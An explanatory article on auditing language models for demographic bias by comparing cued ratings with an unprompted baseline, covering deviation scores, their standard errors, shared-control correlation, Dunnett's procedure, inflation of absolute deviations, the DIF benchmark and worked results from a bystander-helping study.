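# Measuring demographic bias in language model ratings as deviation from an unprompted baseline

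## What a deviation score is and why audits use it

A demographic bias audit of a language model tests whether the model's judgements change with the race, sex, age or other social group of the people involved when all else is the same. Companies and researchers use language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to score job applications, flag offensive comments and assess patients. In many audits, the auditor asks the model to rate something without any demographic information, asks it to rate the same thing with a social group mentioned, and subtracts the first rating from the second. The group's deviation score is the average of these differences over everything the model rated.

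### How a rating audit works

A prompt in such an audit has two or three parts. The item is the thing to rate, such as a résumé, an online comment or a description of a patient. The rating instruction sets the question and the scale. For example, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked models to rate the funding priority of a request for aid from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) and to reply with only the integer. The optional third part is the identity cue, the words that signal a group, such as a name, a label or a longer description of a person.

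The unprompted baseline is the model's rating when the auditor leaves out the demographic cue. The term is slightly misleading because the model still receives a prompt containing the item and the instruction. Each call to the model is a separate run with no memory of earlier ones, so the auditor can submit the same résumé under twenty names, which would be impractical with a human recruiter.

A prompt can state a person's demographics or only imply them. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models the same patient descriptions under eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One condition stated race and sex, and another gave only the patient's name. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) adds a third option, omitting the demographic information, which provides the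 baseline.

The cue used to signal a demographic group can change the direction of bias an audit finds. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested several cues for the same groups across nine combinations of task and model. The direction of bias measured with a single cue differed from the direction found with the majority of cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. A deviation score for "Black applicants" therefore strictly applies only to the names or labels the auditor used.

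### Rating a person and rating as a person

In the audits described so far, the cue describes the person being judged. A second kind of audit tells the model to rate as a member of a group would. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, asked models how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate the toxicity of a text, on five levels from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". They compared these ratings with the ones the same models gave without a demographic profile. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did much the same with 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and five-point ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. They call the rating without a profile the "unconditioned baseline".

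Both families of audit use the same subtraction, but the result means different things. If a patient's race has no bearing on how much a broken leg hurts, the deviation score for race should be zero, and any other value may indicate bias. When the model rates on behalf of a group, zero can be the wrong answer, because real groups do differ in their ratings. In the data that Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than annotators did on average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a step on a five-point scale. A model whose ratings did not change under a Black profile would miss that difference. Audits of this second kind therefore need human ratings to determine what the deviation should be.

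### The arithmetic

Let $r_{i,0}$ be the rating that the model gives item $i$ with no cue, and $r_{i,g}$ its rating of the same item with a cue for group $g$. Over $n$ items the deviation score is

$$D_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{i,g} - r_{i,0}\right).$$

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, gave an early version of this formula for programs that score the toxicity or sentiment of a sentence. They took real online comments, replaced a pronoun with a famous person's name, and averaged the change in score for each name. Their baseline sentences contained "he" or "she" and so already indicated a gender, unlike the unprompted baseline used here.

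Four items are enough to show how the formula behaves.

| Item | Baseline | Group A | Change | Group B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.50 | 3.75 | +0.25 | 4.00 | +0.50 |

Group A has a deviation score of +0.25 and group B has one of +0.50. The group gap, the difference between their mean ratings, is 4.00 − 3.75 = 0.25. Subtracting A's deviation score from B's also gives 0.25, because the baseline is subtracted from both means and cancels. An auditor who cares only about the gap between A and B doesn't need the baseline.

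Here, a score of +0.25 means that one of the four ratings moved by one step and the other three stayed the same, not that all four shifted by a quarter point. With four items and whole-number ratings, no score between 0 and 0.25 is possible.

The averaging also lets opposite changes cancel. If a cue raised two of the four ratings by a step and lowered the other two by a step, the deviation score would be zero although every rating had changed. Some audits therefore also report a flip rate, the share of items whose rating or decision changes in either direction. Beck and colleagues found that adding profiles changed more than 80 percent of one small model's answers in the most extreme cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the answers moved up, down or equally often in both directions.

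### Why auditors subtract

Ratings usually vary far more from item to item than they shift in response to a cue. In the example, the baseline ratings range from 2 to 5, while the auditor is looking for an effect of a fraction of a step. If groups A and B had received different sets of résumés, a slightly stronger set could easily have produced a gap of that size by itself. Subtracting each item's baseline rating from its cued rating removes this problem, because whatever makes item 4 a better résumé than item 1 affects both of item 4's ratings.

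The baseline also gives every group the same zero. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, had ten models answer four yes-or-no style clinical questions about 100 invented patients. Each patient appeared in a control version without demographic details and in 33 versions with them. Comparing those 33 versions with one another would have meant 528 pairs per question. Against a common control there are 33 comparisons, and a reader can line up the results for unhoused, unemployed and transgender patients on one axis without first deciding which group counts as normal. (Their results are odds ratios, which divide where a deviation score subtracts, but the control does the same job.)

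Auditors can also use a deviation score without knowing the right answer. There is no agreed toxicity score for the sentence "I hate Rihanna", but the toxicity model that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined gave it 0.69 and gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90. One can object to that difference without settling what either score should be. The auditor therefore doesn't need to collect human judgements, but does have to assume that the cue should make no difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that it sometimes should, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" deserve different sentiment scores. In a medical audit, a patient's age can likewise be a good reason for a different rating. A deviation of zero also means only that the rating matches the model's own rating without a cue, which may itself be poor.

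The clearest reason to use a baseline rather than just compare groups is that it shows whether each group's cue raised or lowered the ratings. Suppose an audit reports that group B scored 0.25 higher than group A. The cue for B may have raised ratings by 0.25 while the cue for A did nothing, the cue for A may have lowered them by 0.25 while the cue for B did nothing, or, as in the table, both may have raised them by different amounts. All three cases produce the same gap but different deviation scores, and someone who wants to repair the model will want to know whether it marks one group down or another up.

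A Reddit comment in the data of Occhipinti and colleagues shows how much the gap between groups can leave out. The comment mocks male politicians who legislate about women's bodies, and Llama 70B rated how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 5. Instead of collecting a single integer, the researchers calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model assigned to the five answers. The average was 3.47 without a profile, 2.45 with a man's profile and 1.20 with a woman's. The gap of 1.25 between the two profiles suggests an explanation based on how the model imagines women and men. The deviation scores, −1.02 and −2.27, also show that both profiles lowered the rating by more than a full point, which is hard to explain by gender alone. Fagan, Juyaal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Biased Samaritan* that studies without a neutral control cannot detect patterns of this sort.

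In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) formalize the choice between the two comparisons after surveying 146 papers on bias in language technology. A pairwise metric measures whether and how much groups differ from each other. A background metric compares each group with a reference, which can be the whole set of examples, a privileged group, or the original text before anyone added a cue, depending on what the auditor wants to know. Only a comparison with the original text yields a deviation score. Czarnowska and colleagues also warn against averaging a background metric over all groups into a single bias score, because the average hides which groups contributed to it. Many of the metrics in their survey also take absolute differences, which discards the sign, the reason for using a baseline.

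### The older design: comparing groups with each other

Social scientists ran audits long before language models existed, mostly without a baseline. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) describes the audit study as a field experiment that detects discrimination where surveys fail, because people asked about their prejudices tend to give socially acceptable answers. Early labour-market audits sent pairs of actors to job interviews, one from a minority and one white, matched on height, age, dress and manner. However, no two people match perfectly, and the actors knew the study's purpose, which may have affected their behaviour.

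Correspondence audits use written applications instead of actors. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively white names and half distinctively African-American names, based on Massachusetts birth records. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, résumé quality was similar on average in the two groups, leaving the names to explain the gap.

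This experiment included no résumés without names and did not need them. It tested whether employers treat Black and white applicants differently, and the gap between the groups shows whether they do. The finding of discrimination holds whether a white name helps or a Black name hurts relative to an applicant with no race. Such an applicant would also be hard to invent. Real applications carry names, so an employer might well discard one without a name as a mistake, and its callback rate would measure the reaction to an odd application.

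Language models will rate a résumé with no name, which made the unprompted baseline a practical option. But adding any cue may change a rating, whichever group the cue signals, and every deviation score includes this common shift.

Many model audits still use the older design. Young and Matthews compared each of their other seven identities with a White man, on the same case and with the same sampling seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while generating text. This keeps the item-by-item subtraction and its benefits. The results are gaps between each group and White men, who serve as the zero point.

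### Is +0.25 a lot?

Another four items would probably have given group A a different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary from one sample of items to the next. It is calculated from the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a set of values from their mean. For group A's four changes (+1, 0, 0, 0), the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing it by the square root of the number of items gives a standard error of 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is as large as the score. The standard error would have been about 0.80 if the auditor had treated the baseline and group A columns as ratings of unrelated items instead of pairing them.

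A 95 percent confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range of plausible true values. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For group A, the interval runs from about −0.55 to +1.05, so four items are too few to tell whether the cue lowers ratings by as much as half a step or raises them by as much as a whole step.

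Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time when the cue has no effect. One simple test assumes that, without an effect, each change was as likely to be down as up, and calculates how often random signs would give a score at least as far from zero. For group A they always would, because only one rating changed and the score is 0.25 from zero with either sign. For group B they would half the time. Even if all four ratings had risen by one step, random signs would give a score that far from zero in 2 of 16 arrangements, or 12.5 percent, which is still above 5 percent.

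The 5 percent threshold is also meant for a single comparison. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) uses a stricter, corrected threshold because it includes 36 planned comparisons, and about two of them would cross the 5 percent threshold by chance if no bias existed. None of the 36 crossed the corrected threshold.

Power is the probability that a study will reach significance when there is a true effect of a given size. On the test described above, the four-item audit has a power of zero because its lowest possible p-value is 12.5 percent, so a finding of "no significant difference" from it carries no information. Larger studies can also have low power. In their first study, which used six patient descriptions, Young and Matthews found no significant difference between groups in opioid recommendations. They could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points,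 so they reported only that they had detected no difference.

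## The error a shared baseline brings into every group's score

An audit of eight groups uses the same baseline ratings in all eight deviation scores. If the model happened to rate a few items low in the baseline runs, all eight scores will be too high. Checking each group's standard error separately does not reveal this shared error. Splitting a rating into its parts shows how large the error can be and which comparisons it does not affect.

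### The parts of a rating

Suppose the model rates item $i$ in run $j$, first with no cue and then with a cue for group $g$:

$$r_{i,0,j} = \mu_i + \varepsilon_{i,0,j}$$

$$r_{i,g,j} = \mu_i + \gamma + \beta_g + u_{i,g} + \varepsilon_{i,g,j}$$

The item's level, $\mu_i$, is the average rating it would get over infinitely many runs without a cue. The common shift, $\gamma$, is the change in rating that any identity cue causes, and the group effect, $\beta_g$, is the further change caused by the cue for group $g$. A cue may affect some items more than others, and the item-by-group variation, $u_{i,g}$, accounts for this and averages zero over items. Run noise, $\varepsilon$, is the difference between the rating in one run and the average over many identical runs.

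Subtracting the first line from the second and averaging over items removes the item levels. With bars for averages, what remains is

$$D_g = \gamma + \beta_g + \bar{u}_g + \bar{\varepsilon}_g - \bar{\varepsilon}_0.$$

The last three terms are as likely to be positive as negative, so the deviation score estimates $\gamma + \beta_g$, the common shift plus the group effect. For the gap between groups A and B,

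$$D_A - D_B = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + (\bar{u}_A - \bar{u}_B) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_A - \bar{\varepsilon}_B).$$

Both the common shift and the baseline's noise, $\bar{\varepsilon}_0$, have cancelled.

Separating the common shift $\gamma$ from the group effects $\beta_g$ requires a convention. The usual one sets the average group effect across the audited groups to zero, which makes the common shift equal to the mean deviation score. For the Reddit comment about male politicians, where a man's profile moved Llama 70B's rating by −1.02 and a woman's by −2.27, this gives a common shift of about −1.6 and group effects of about +0.6 and −0.6. Adding a third profile would change all these numbers even if the first two ratings stayed the same. Under this convention, the common shift also includes any prejudice that affects every audited group equally, so it isn't automatically harmless.

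### The variance of a deviation score

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of run noise and $\tau$ that of the item-by-group variation. The auditor has $n$ items and collects $K$ runs per item for each group and $K_0$ runs per item for the baseline. If all the errors are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_g) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{K_0}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(D_A - D_B) = \frac{2}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

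The standard error is the square root of the variance. The table gives it for $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.3$ rating points, which are invented values chosen for convenience.

| Items | Baseline runs per item | Runs per item for each group | Standard error, deviation score | Standard error, group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.068 |
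| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.058 |

Running the baseline ten times instead of once makes the deviation score slightly more precise but does not improve the group gap. Extra baseline runs shrink only the run noise, $\sigma^2/K_0$. They do not reduce $\tau^2$, and with 50 items even unlimited runs leave a standard error of 0.042. Using 200 items with one run each is about as precise as using 50 items with ten runs each for both the group and the baseline, and it takes 400 model calls for one group plus the baseline instead of 1,000.

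*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in benchmark scores in the same way. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to one question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the standard error of the difference between two typical models is about 4 percentage points when both answer each problem once, and 1 to 2 points after averaging over many answers. Averaging helps that much because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in these comparisons. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, so the proportions may differ for ratings.

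An auditor can leave $\tau$ out of the formula when asking only how the model treats these 50 résumés, but needs it to make a claim about résumés in general.

### One baseline under every bar

Every deviation score contains the same $\bar{\varepsilon}_0$, so the scores are positively correlated. The covariance between any two is $\sigma^2/(nK_0)$. If the baseline and each group have the same number of runs, and run noise is the only error, each score has variance $2\sigma^2/(nK)$. Half of that variance comes from the baseline, so any two groups' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the baseline has $c$ times as many runs as each group, the correlation is $1/(1+c)$.

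A correlation of 0.5 between groups' scores makes it much more likely that all the bars in a chart fall on the same side of zero. Suppose there are eight groups whose cues have no effect. If each group had its own separate baseline, all eight bars would point the same way in 2 of 256 audits, or 0.8 percent. With one shared baseline, there are nine averages, eight for the groups and one for the baseline, all drawn from the same distribution. The bars all point the same way whenever the baseline is the lowest or highest of the nine, which happens in 2 of 9 audits, or 22 percent. Eight bars on one side of zero are therefore much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

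The correlation also affects the standard error of the gap between two groups' scores. If each deviation score has a standard error of 0.10, a reader might treat the two errors as independent and calculate a standard error of 0.14 for the gap. The correct figure is 0.10 if run noise is the only error and the numbers of runs are equal.

Correlations close to the predicted one occur in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better than the current version. Each round compares four rewrites with the same current version on the same tasks. The paper's measurements imply correlations of 0.40 to 0.56 between the errors in the rewrites' measured gains.

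In one medical trial, the shared control may have misled people for years. Kudenchuk and Hallstrom (2008) reexamined the trial in *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control*. It assigned equal numbers of heart-failure patients to a defibrillator, the drug amiodarone or a placebo. Overall, the defibrillator cut deaths by 23 percent and the drug had no significant effect. In patients with milder disease, the death rate relative to placebo was 0.54 with the defibrillator and 0.85 with the drug. In sicker patients, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.44. Some doctors concluded that defibrillators don't help sicker patients, although earlier trials had found the opposite.

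But two very different treatments had both looked much worse in the same patients, as they would if the placebo group had been unusually lucky. Comparing the drug directly with the defibrillator removes the placebo group, and the ratio was 1.57 in milder patients and 1.24 in sicker ones, which is not a significant difference. Across seven subgroup comparisons, the two treatments' results had a correlation of 0.92, while Kudenchuk and Hallstrom expected about 0.55 from the shared control. The p-value for that excess was 0.052, and they had only published summaries, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

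When every group's score differs from the baseline by about the same amount, the difference can come from chance error in the baseline or from a real shift common to all the groups. The auditor can easily collect the baseline again to check. A real shift will remain when the scores are compared with the new baseline, while a difference caused by chance error in the old one will mostly disappear.

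The weakest assumption in the variance formula is that the errors are independent. Adding a cue may raise the ratings of some items and lower those of others, regardless of which group it names. If so, $u_{i,A}$ and $u_{i,B}$ are similar for the same item, which raises the correlation between deviation scores, and more baseline runs cannot remove that increase. According to Wang, when two conditions resemble each other and both differ strongly from the baseline, each one's difference from the baseline varies far more than the difference between the two. Two prompts that name a group probably resemble each other more than either resembles a prompt with no person in it. In that case, the gap between two groups is more precise than the table suggests.

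### Dunnett's comparison with a control

Statisticians met this problem in agriculture and drug testing, where many treatments often share one control. Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, pointed out that an earlier method had wrongly treated such comparisons as independent. His procedure gives each treatment a confidence interval for its difference from the control. The intervals are wide enough that, in 95 percent of studies, all of them contain the true differences.

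One of Dunnett's examples compares three chemical treatments of fabric with a standard process, using three pieces of fabric for each. The mean breaking strengths were 50 pounds for the standard and 61, 52 and 45 for the treatments, and the standard error of a difference between two means was 3.56 pounds. An interval for a single comparison would extend 2.31 standard errors each way, putting the first treatment's advantage between about 3 and 19 pounds. His multiplier for three comparisons is 2.94, which widens the interval to between 0 and 22 pounds.

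For eight groups and a large sample, the multiplier in his table is 2.71 instead of the usual 1.96. A deviation score with a standard error of 0.10 then needs an interval of about ±0.27 rather than ±0.20. These intervals cover only each group's difference from the baseline, so comparing two groups with each other requires a different procedure. Methods that cover every pair give wider intervals than an auditor needs for the baseline comparisons alone.

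If no cue has an effect, eight unadjusted tests at the 5 percent threshold produce 0.4 false positives on average, whether the groups share one baseline or each have their own. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of how regulators treat trials with several treatments, notes that a common control does, however, make it less likely that there will be any false positives and more likely that there will be two or more. In an audit, most unbiased models therefore pass, but one that fails by chance is more likely to appear biased against several groups at once.

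Sharing a control also changes how many runs it should get. One more baseline run improves all $k$ groups' scores, while one more run for a single group improves only that group's. An extra baseline run lowers the variance of each score by roughly $\sigma^2/(nK_0^2)$, so over $k$ scores the gain is $k\sigma^2/(nK_0^2)$. An extra run for one group gains $\sigma^2/(nK^2)$. The best allocation makes these equal, which gives

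$$K_0 = \sqrt{k}\,K.$$

For eight groups, the baseline should therefore get about 2.8 times as many runs as each group, and for two groups, about 1.4 times as many. Dunnett credits the rule to earlier writers and tested it with his joint intervals. He found that the best ratio is only slightly below the square root of the number of groups at 95 percent confidence, but considerably below it at 75 percent.

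Moving runs from the groups to the baseline makes deviation scores only modestly more precise. Suppose an auditor can make 90 runs per item for eight groups and a baseline. An equal split gives each condition ten runs. Giving the baseline 26 runs and each group 8 reduces the run-noise part of a deviation score's standard error by about 10 percent, and lowers the correlation between scores from 0.5 to 0.24. However, it increases the run-noise part of the standard error of a gap between two groups by 12 percent, because each group has fewer runs. An auditor who mainly wants to measure gaps is better off leaving those runs with the groups.

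### Absolute deviations without bias

Some audits average the absolute values of the deviations to get one number for how strongly a model reacts to demographic cues. That number is positive even when the model has no bias.

With run noise of 0.5 points, 50 items and one run per condition, each average rating has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{50} = 0.07$. The deviation score combines two of them, so its standard error is 0.10. If no cue has any effect, the signed score averages zero over many audits. Its absolute value averages

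$$\sqrt{2/\pi} \times 0.10 \approx 0.08,$$

assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. Averaging over more groups doesn't bring this down, because every group contributes about 0.08. The excess matters most when true effects are small. A true deviation of 0.10 gives an average absolute value of about 0.12, but one of 0.30 gives almost exactly 0.30.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved this upward bias for the mean absolute deviation and some related summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups. In simulations, all six summaries they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstated the true differences. The overstatement grew as they divided the same 5,000 people into more groups, because smaller groups gave noisier estimates.

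Squared deviation scores are easier to correct than absolute values because noise raises their average by a known amount, the squared standard error. In the example, a model without bias has an average squared deviation of 0.01, and subtracting $0.10^2$ leaves zero. Lum and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to the variance between groups for a program that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The program's ability to identify high earners seemed to differ clearly by race and by age before the correction, but afterward they could not rule out that there was no difference.

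The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval for such a measure, draws new samples from the data and recalculates the measure for each one, which adds a second layer of sampling noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally large groups with identical true performance, the bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value. Intervals corrected for both layers of noise contained it in 99.7 percent of simulations.

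Distances between texts have the same problem as absolute ratings. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) had five models write dialogue for 100 social situations, with and without demographic descriptions of the two speakers. They measured the change in meaning by cosine distance, which is zero for two texts with the same numerical representation and otherwise positive. Any rewording counts as a change, so an average distance above zero is not evidence of bias. Tan and Lee mostly compare one identity's distance with another's, which is safer. For example, they infer that the models' default speaker is middle-aged, white and male, among other traits, because those descriptions changed the text least.

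### The DIF benchmark

The Demographic Implicit Fairness benchmark, or DIF, uses absolute deviations to rank models. Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, gave eight open-weight models 1,000 multiple-choice maths problems under a baseline persona, "a helpful American assistant", and then with a word such as "Asian" or "Female" added. The benchmark scores correct answers rather than ratings, and its baseline already names a nationality. The arithmetic is otherwise that of a deviation score without the sign. Let $c_0$ be the number of correct answers with the baseline persona and $c_p$ the number with demographic persona $p$. The bias value $B$ is the average distance from the baseline over $m$ personas, as a share of $c_0$, and the DIF follows from it:

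$$B = \frac{|c_1 - c_0| + |c_2 - c_0| + \dots + |c_m - c_0|}{m\,c_0}, \qquad \text{DIF} = 100 - 100\sqrt{B}.$$

A DIF of 100 means that no persona changed the number of correct answers. Yin and Huang take the square root of the bias values because they are small and would otherwise be hard to tell apart. The square root also magnifies noise, so an average deviation of 1 percent of the baseline takes ten points off the score. Google's Gemma model answered 472 problems correctly with the baseline persona and between 463 and 477 with the 21 others. The average absolute difference was 3.4 problems, which gives a DIF of 91.4.

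The baseline's position can account for much of the score. Mistral 7B answered 258 problems correctly with the baseline persona and fewer with 19 of the 21 others. Their scores differed from the baseline by 26 problems on average, but from their own mean by only 14. Much of the model's low DIF of 68.5 therefore comes from the gap between the baseline and the other personas as a group.

These results contain no ordinary run noise, because Yin and Huang made the models choose the most probable word at every step, which should give the same answer each time. But any extra word in a prompt can by chance change a few answers from right to wrong or back, and repeating the run would give the same changes. Yin and Huang therefore also calculated the bias score for "null" personas, which had random strings in place of the demographic word, and compared the two sets of scores with a t-test, a standard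 test for a difference between means. The real personas had significantly higher bias scores in four of the eight models, including Mistral.

For the other four, a random string may have changed the answers about as much as a demographic word did. The published DIF doesn't subtract that change, so the ranking can differ from the test results. Llama 3.3 70B has a DIF of 91.6 and passed the test, while Llama 3 8B has a worse score, 89.1, and did not pass.

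Yin and Huang also let the models choose their words with some randomness and took the most common of three answers, which changed the scores a lot. Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.8 without randomness and between 53.5 and 76.9 across five settings with it. Phi 3.5 scored worse in all five, as expected if noise inflates absolute deviations, but Mistral scored better in all five, so inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

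### Items chosen by their baseline rating

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a cue raises the ratings of weak applications, so they pick the résumés with the lowest stored baseline ratings, rate those again with names, and subtract the stored ratings. Every group will appear to benefit, even if names make no difference.

Some of the chosen résumés are weak, while others are average but got low ratings by chance. That chance error doesn't repeat, so their next ratings are higher on average, an effect called regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005), an epidemiology guide, notes that the effect grows with measurement error and is most noticeable when researchers select a subsample by its baseline value.

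To estimate the size of this error, suppose that résumés' levels average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1, that run noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both are normally distributed. Real differences between résumés then account for $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$ of the variance in single ratings. If the chosen résumés have an average stored rating of 1.5, they lie 1.5 points below the mean, and only 80 percent of that distance is real. Their next ratings will average 1.8, which gives every group a deviation score of +0.30 without any bias. Choosing résumés with an average stored rating of 4.5 gives −0.30.

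Averaging more stored runs for each résumé reduces the false deviation. If each stored rating were the average of five runs and the chosen résumés again averaged 1.5, the false deviation would be about 0.07. Adding more résumés only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The error doesn't affect the gaps between groups, because it shifts every group's score by the same amount.

The effect also occurs when items are selected by their later scores. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, which criticizes experiments that select trials by participants' ratings, points out that scores chosen for being extreme on the second occasion were more moderate on the first. An auditor who selects the items rated highest under a cue and then checks their baselines will find an apparent increase for the same reason.

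Hu and Tang measured how much selection can inflate a reference score that stays in use. In their loops, the current instruction had been selected because it scored well on a small set of tasks, and later rewrites had to score higher on the same tasks to replace it. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 tasks, the gap between its score on those tasks and its accuracy on fresh tasks was 13.6 percentage points larger than the starting instruction's gap. With 256 tasks, it was 1.7 points larger. Every later comparison subtracts the inflated reference score, so a new instruction that is just as good can look worse, unless it does well on the same tasks for the same reasons. An auditor who tries several neutral prompts and keeps the one with the highest ratings as the baseline creates the same problem.

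The remedy is to select items with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a company switches from one commercial model to another, screened 11 benchmarks for questions that models answer correctly only some of the time, then left the screening data out of the main analysis. In an audit, this requires one new baseline run per chosen item. The new run also prevents errors that would arise if the model had changed since the auditor stored the old ratings. Dunnett similarly argued for including a control in each experiment because past experience with it is often unreliable due to changed conditions.

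## Experiments with an unprompted control

For *The Biased Samaritan*, Fagan and colleagues wrote 103 scenarios in which someone could step in to help, with four wordings of each. They asked ten language models to rate from 1 to 100 how likely the person was to do so. The prompts in the unprompted control mention only a "person". The others name a race, gender or age group, mostly in two or three phrasings, such as "African American person" and "Black person". For each model, the researchers compared each group with the control using a paired t-test.

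The study dates from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all ten that it tested. Its results are still useful because the appendix lists every model's mean rating for every group, which is enough to calculate both the deviation scores and the group gaps.

| Group | Average deviation | Range over ten models | Models above control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.49 | −2.54 to +2.09 | 1 |
| Women | +1.77 | +0.48 to +3.36 | 10 |
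| Non-binary people | +6.69 | −1.23 to +11.85 | 9 |
| White | −0.17 | −7.62 to +5.59 | 7 |
| Asian | +3.76 | −4.52 to +8.15 | 8 |
| African American | +4.68 | −5.87 to +11.23 | 8 |
| American Indian | +5.58 | −1.73 to +11.01 | 8 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | +7.54 | +2.68 to +12.53 | 10 |
| Teenagers | −2.65 | −5.66 to +0.30 | 1 |
| Young adults | +1.31 | −0.03 to +2.69 | 9 |
| Middle-aged people | +0.81 | −0.37 to +3.28 | 7 |
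| Seniors | +4.25 | +2.11 to +6.37 | 10 |

Most groups scored above the control. On a five-point scale, the deviation would be 0.07 of a step for women and 0.27 for non-binary people. The average deviation for White people is close to zero only because large deviations cancel out across models, mainly −7.62 in GPT-4 Turbo and +5.59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Twelve groups and ten models make 120 tests. If no cue had any effect, about six tests would cross the 5 percent threshold by chance, and Fagan and colleagues mention no correction for this. The simplest correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.04 percent. Deviations of five or ten points would probably remain significant, but many of those below one point would not.

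### A negative deviation with a positive gap

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings by race show why an audit needs to state which comparison it is making. The control averaged 66.82.

| Group | Mean rating | Deviation score | Gap from White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 59.20 | −7.62 | 0 |
| African American | 60.95 | −5.87 | +1.75 |
| Asian | 62.30 | −4.52 | +3.10 |
| American Indian | 65.09 | −1.73 | +5.89 |
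| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 69.50 | +2.68 | +10.30 |

The deviation score for African American people is −5.87, which is the change in rating when someone adds "Black" or "African American" to a prompt about a person. However, the model rates a person labelled Black 1.75 points higher than a person labelled White. An auditor could therefore correctly report that the model rates African American people lower than the baseline or that it rates them higher than White people.

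Whether the gap or the deviation matters depends on how people will use the model. If every record it rates lists a race, no record resembles the control, and the gap measures how the model treats one applicant or patient relative to another. But some writers mention race only when the person isn't White. The model then rates "a Black person" alongside "a person", and the deviation of −5.87 matters.

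The gap between African American and White people is also more consistent across models than the deviation from the baseline. All ten models rated African American people above White people, by 1.75 to 10.50 points, but the deviation for African American people was positive in eight models and negative in two. Much of that inconsistency comes from the shift common to all the racial groups. Measured as the average of the five racial deviations, this shift ranges from −3.4 in GPT-4 Turbo to +9.6 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

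### Wording, repeat runs and three controls

Changing the wording of a scenario moved the ratings more than most of the demographic cues did. For the control, the spread across wordings ranged from 4.7 points in GPT-4o to 8.1 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several times the average deviation for women. Subtracting the control rating removes any effect that a wording has equally on the control and the group, so the spread is less of a problem than its size suggests.

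Even if wording affected the control and the group independently, averaging over prompts would reduce the noise. If the spread is a standard deviation of 6 points, a deviation would have a standard error of about 0.4 with 412 prompts for each phrasing (103 scenarios in four wordings), or about 0.8 with 103 prompts. It is not entirely clear which count applies, because the paper's total of roughly 2,800 prompts matches 103 scenarios times 27 phrasings, with no factor of four. An average deviation of 1.77 in a single model would be clear with 412 prompts per phrasing but borderline with 103.

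Fagan and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. No mean rating changed by more than 0.34 points. GPT-4o mini's deviation for non-binary people was +7.19 in the first run and +7.33 in the second, so variation between runs cannot explain it. The smallest deviations were less stable. The deviation for White people in GPT-4o mini went from +0.20 to −0.15, and the deviation for middle-aged people in DeepSeek V3 went from −0.07 to +0.56.

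In the repeat, the largest change and most of the other large ones were in controls. This is probably because the control has only one phrasing, while most group means average two or three. The control therefore gets fewer runs than most groups, although an audit with several groups should give it more.
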